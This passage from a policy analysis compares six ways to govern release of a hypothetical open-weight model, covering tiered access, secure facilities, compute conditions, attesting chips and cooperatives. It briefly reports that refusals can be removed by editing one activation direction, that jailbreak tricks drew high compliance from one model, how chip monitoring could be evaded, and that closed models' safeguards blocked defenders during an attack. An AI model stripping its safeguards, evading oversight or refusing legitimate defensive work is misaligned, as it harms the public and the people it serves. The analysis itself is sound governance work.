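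Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that rules tied to a model's characteristics quickly go out of date, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would regulate large AI developers instead. Toh and Jain respond by treating training compute only as a rough minimum and using tests of dangerous abilities to decide who may download a model. These tests would cover Model X even if a small company had built it, whereas rules for large companies would not.

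A harder problem for tiers is that developers elsewhere may publish a model equivalent to a restricted one. Toh and Jain accept this and claim only that tiers would make releases of frontier weights rarer and more expensive. They also admit that restricting the best models concentrates power, which they hope to offset with a broad middle tier and supervised access to the top tier. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They think withholding these models may still be the safest course, especially if many governments and experts agree.

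### Release on a schedule

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including those about how much they produce and when. AI companies' lawyers worry that joint safety work could look like such an agreement. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for the lawyers to let researchers discuss security with their counterparts at other companies, and that small start-ups may find this even harder. OpenAI and Anthropic used only models already on the market in their 2025 joint evaluation, possibly for the same reason, according to Lawfare. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

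Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, a laboratory would get legal protection for cooperating on security only if it also published open-weight models on schedule, once each had passed an independent evaluation. Suppose a laboratory's flagship model from eight months ago is now due for release. If it passes the evaluation, anyone can download it and hosts can compete to serve it. If the evaluator passes it by mistake, the release cannot be undone, and the only remedy is to be more careful with the next model.

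Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can already download, is about three months behind the best closed models, and Model X would be five months behind Kimi. Releasing Model X earlier would attract more users, but it would also be more dangerous and cost the laboratory more in lost sales. The Manhattan Institute concedes that a release must be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to companies' intellectual property. It argues that some models can meet all three conditions, though the range is narrow. Distrust of Chinese models might widen that range a little. The institute cites a 2025 test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking tricks, compared with 8% for American models.

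Laboratories may also refuse the bargain if they can cooperate without it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt the need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

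The Manhattan Institute can reply that the protection must be worth something to the laboratories, since they keep asking for it. A 2014 government statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Protecting that kind of coordination would be more valuable to the laboratories but would also pose a greater danger to competition. Small developers would have to publish only if they wanted the protection.

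### Access inside a secure facility

Researchers who can only send questions to a hosted model can't examine the calculations inside it. A secure facility could let vetted researchers examine those calculations and fine-tune the model without the weights ever leaving its machines. Staff would check whatever the researchers took out.

Thinking Machines compares this kind of safety research to crash-testing cars. It points out that researchers needed open weights to discover how shallow refusals are. One team found it could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in the model's internal activity. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government also help independent researchers get access to certain closed models.

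Özcan and colleagues cite two collections of medical data as precedents for controlled access: dbGaP, an American government archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which holds such data on half a million volunteers. Both vet researchers and hold them to security standards. An archive can either send approved researchers a copy or have them work on its own computers, and this choice would matter a great deal for Model X. If 200 institutions each had a copy and a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 87% (1 − 0.99^200), compared with 1% for a single facility with the same security. A leak would also let any attacker use the model, whereas a leaked medical record mainly harms the patient.

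Renting 64 chips, enough to run only one copy of the model, would cost about $1.4 million a year at the earlier price of $2.50 per chip per hour, before staff and security. A government could afford that, but a small developer probably could not and would have to use somebody else's facility. Ordinary programmers looking for a cheaper model would get nothing, so this design would hardly affect prices.

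Vetting can also fail people who need help quickly. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 during the July attack because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked their requests. A committee that took a month to approve applications would have been too slow to help them.

Thinking Machines accepts that access must widen quickly enough for defenders to learn something useful. It recommends giving them early access, as Anthropic did when it gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. But AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that members had exclusive access to a model Anthropic described as far better than anything public, and cites an argument that the arrangement could break antitrust law. A company left out of such a group has to compete with members who have the better model.

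### Public compute with conditions

Operators of public supercomputers already screen applicants. A government could put Model X on one of these machines and require users to prove who they are, test whatever they build, and publish their results. Because the weights would stay on the machine, the operator would have the same controls as any other host.

Gomes expects subsidised access to monitored machines to keep more AI use auditable than a restriction that offers no alternative. This seems likely for a university that has no chips of its own. It is less likely for a company that would have to share its results with competitors, so the publication rule might discourage some of the small developers who would benefit most from free chips.

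The publication rule also needs exceptions. Anyone who fine-tunes Model X and publishes the altered weights has in effect published Model X, so researchers would have to publish their methods and findings but keep the weights private. If they found a serious flaw in a bank's software, they would also have to wait until the bank had fixed it before publishing.

Garrido-Merchán observes that administrators decide who may use the American and European programmes, and how much time each user gets. He suggests an elected allocation board or a council of user institutions instead. Either would make it harder for a minister to exclude a critic, though the government could still cut the budget. Elected boards may have their own favourites, since existing users would choose the people who judge newcomers.

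A determined attacker can avoid all these conditions by downloading another model. Gomes admits that people who want to evade oversight will still manage to. If models as good as Model X are already public, the checks will mostly affect honest users.

### Chips that can prove how people use them

Gomes would move some of the oversight into the chips themselves. One proposal he discusses, called FlexHEG, would put a security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor could prove to an outsider that the owner had followed a rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run, without revealing the model or its data. Engineers call this kind of proof attestation. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

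1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. A model trained with roughly frontier levels of compute runs only as an approved copy on chips that can identify it.
3. Chips regularly prove that they still comply, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

For machines without a network connection, owners could renew a licence from time to time.

These rules would do little about Model X. Removing its refusals would take far too little computation to trigger the first rule. The second rule might not cover a model eight months behind the frontier. If it did, the developer would probably have to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could use them, and Model X would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

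Old chips are another problem. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and all new ones follow the rules. After three years, only an eighth of the chips would be outside the system. Gomes reasonably compares this to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. But Model X needs only 64 chips, so an attacker could run it on a tiny part of that eighth. Smuggling would add to the supply. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to run more than 80 copies of Model X.

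The design is better suited to large training runs, which need thousands of chips. Even there, its closest precedent is a paper-based system, the American Validated End User programme. Since 2007, the programme has let approved foreign buyers receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each item, provided they accept monitoring. Some ordinary processors already have secure areas, but large models need the faster graphics chips, which ran models about 12 times faster on average in one comparison that Gomes cites.

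Whoever can switch off a chip for breaking a safety rule may also be able to switch off one used by a newspaper or a foreign hospital. To limit this danger, Gomes proposes that several parties would have to approve any shutdown with their own cryptographic keys, as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to authorise their use. He would also have independent auditors inspect a permanent log of every action, make the rules expire unless governments renew them, and give civil society groups seats in the oversight body. These are good protections if the keys belong to parties with different interests, but they are much weaker if one government can pressure all the key holders or the few companies that design and make the chips.

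### Shared ownership

In a commons, as Garrido-Merchán uses the term, a defined group shares a resource and makes the rules for it. Members can therefore exclude outsiders, unlike a developer that publishes weights for everyone. Data cooperatives already work this way. Their members pool their data, vote on how to use it and share the proceeds. Hospitals can also train a model together without exchanging patients' records. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the weight changes to a coordinator, which combines them.

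Suppose 200 universities, hospitals and small companies wanted to build Model X. A final training run the size of the largest Chinese one, 2 × 10^25 calculations, would take about 14 million chip-hours and cost about $35 million at the same rental price, or roughly $174,000 per member. Staff, data and failed experiments could easily multiply that cost, and the members would have to pay again for a successor. They would elect a board to decide who could join, what uses to forbid and whether to publish the weights.

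The board would have trouble enforcing its decisions. Garrido-Merchán finds that AI commons have few penalties short of expulsion. A hospital group, for example, can only exclude a member that sends corrupted updates. An expelled member of the Model X group might also keep its copy of the weights. The group could prevent this by running the model on shared machines, but members would then depend on whoever ran those machines. BLOOM's developers didn't have to worry about members keeping copies because they published the weights.

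The most serious objection is that the members would still need someone else's compute to train the next model. Garrido-Merchán therefore proposes combining a cooperative that provides the data, a public supercomputer for training, and a collaboration that develops the model.

More bodies mean more meetings and more chances to disagree. He warns that voting can also go wrong, for example when few members take part or when votes are allocated by digital tokens, which lets the richest members take over. Giving each institution one vote would prevent that takeover, but a company that paid half the cost probably wouldn't accept it.

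### The six designs compared

| Design | Who can use Model X | Who can refuse | What happens after a mistake | Can small developers comply? | New centre of power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Vetted organisations, or everyone if marginal risk decides | The body that assigns tiers | It can relax a tier but can't recall weights | Only with help to pay for tests | Yes, the assessor |
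| Scheduled release | Everyone, if the model passes | The evaluator, before release | Nobody can recall the weights | Yes, they needn't take part | Possibly, the cooperating laboratories |
| Secure facility | Approved researchers and defenders | The operator | The operator can end access unless the weights leak | Yes, in a shared facility | Yes, the operator |
| Conditional public compute | Approved applicants | Officials or an elected board | The operator can stop users or correct the model | Mostly, if they can publish results | Yes, the government |
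| Attesting chips | Anyone with the weights and suitable chips | Whoever controls the licences | Key holders can restrict new chips but not old ones | Yes, if they can get the chips | Yes, chipmakers and key holders |
| Shared ownership | Members | The members' board | Members can correct shared copies but not leaked ones | Yes, if they can pay their share | Possibly, the board or richest members |

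For Model X as described, it seems best to offer hosted access for a few weeks before publishing its weights. Defenders would have some time to prepare, and everyone would then get another model that no provider could withdraw. A longer delay would prevent little misuse, because attackers probably have an equivalent.

If Model X would be the first downloadable model with its hacking abilities, the developer should instead keep the weights in a secure facility or on its own servers while software companies use the model to find and repair flaws. Programmers would lose relatively little by waiting, because they can already download better models for ordinary work. The assessor would have to review the decision whenever someone else publishes a similar model.

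### Who tests the models

Every design that lets people download a model depends on somebody testing that model competently and on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluator couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute concludes that such a requirement is only as effective as the agency's staffing and tools allow. It thinks a government evaluator might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are about five frontier laboratories to cover.

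Covering small developers as well would increase the work. Suppose an agency has four teams and each evaluation takes a team six weeks. The agency could then test about 35 models a year. Five laboratories that each release a model every two months would submit 30, and 20 small developers submitting one each would bring the total to 50. If developers could release their models once a deadline passed, about 15 would go out untested. If they had to wait for a test instead, officials could favour a company by testing its model first, without formally refusing anyone else's. A public queue would make such favouritism harder to hide, and quick initial tests could clear the least capable models, leaving the teams more time for those that might be dangerous.
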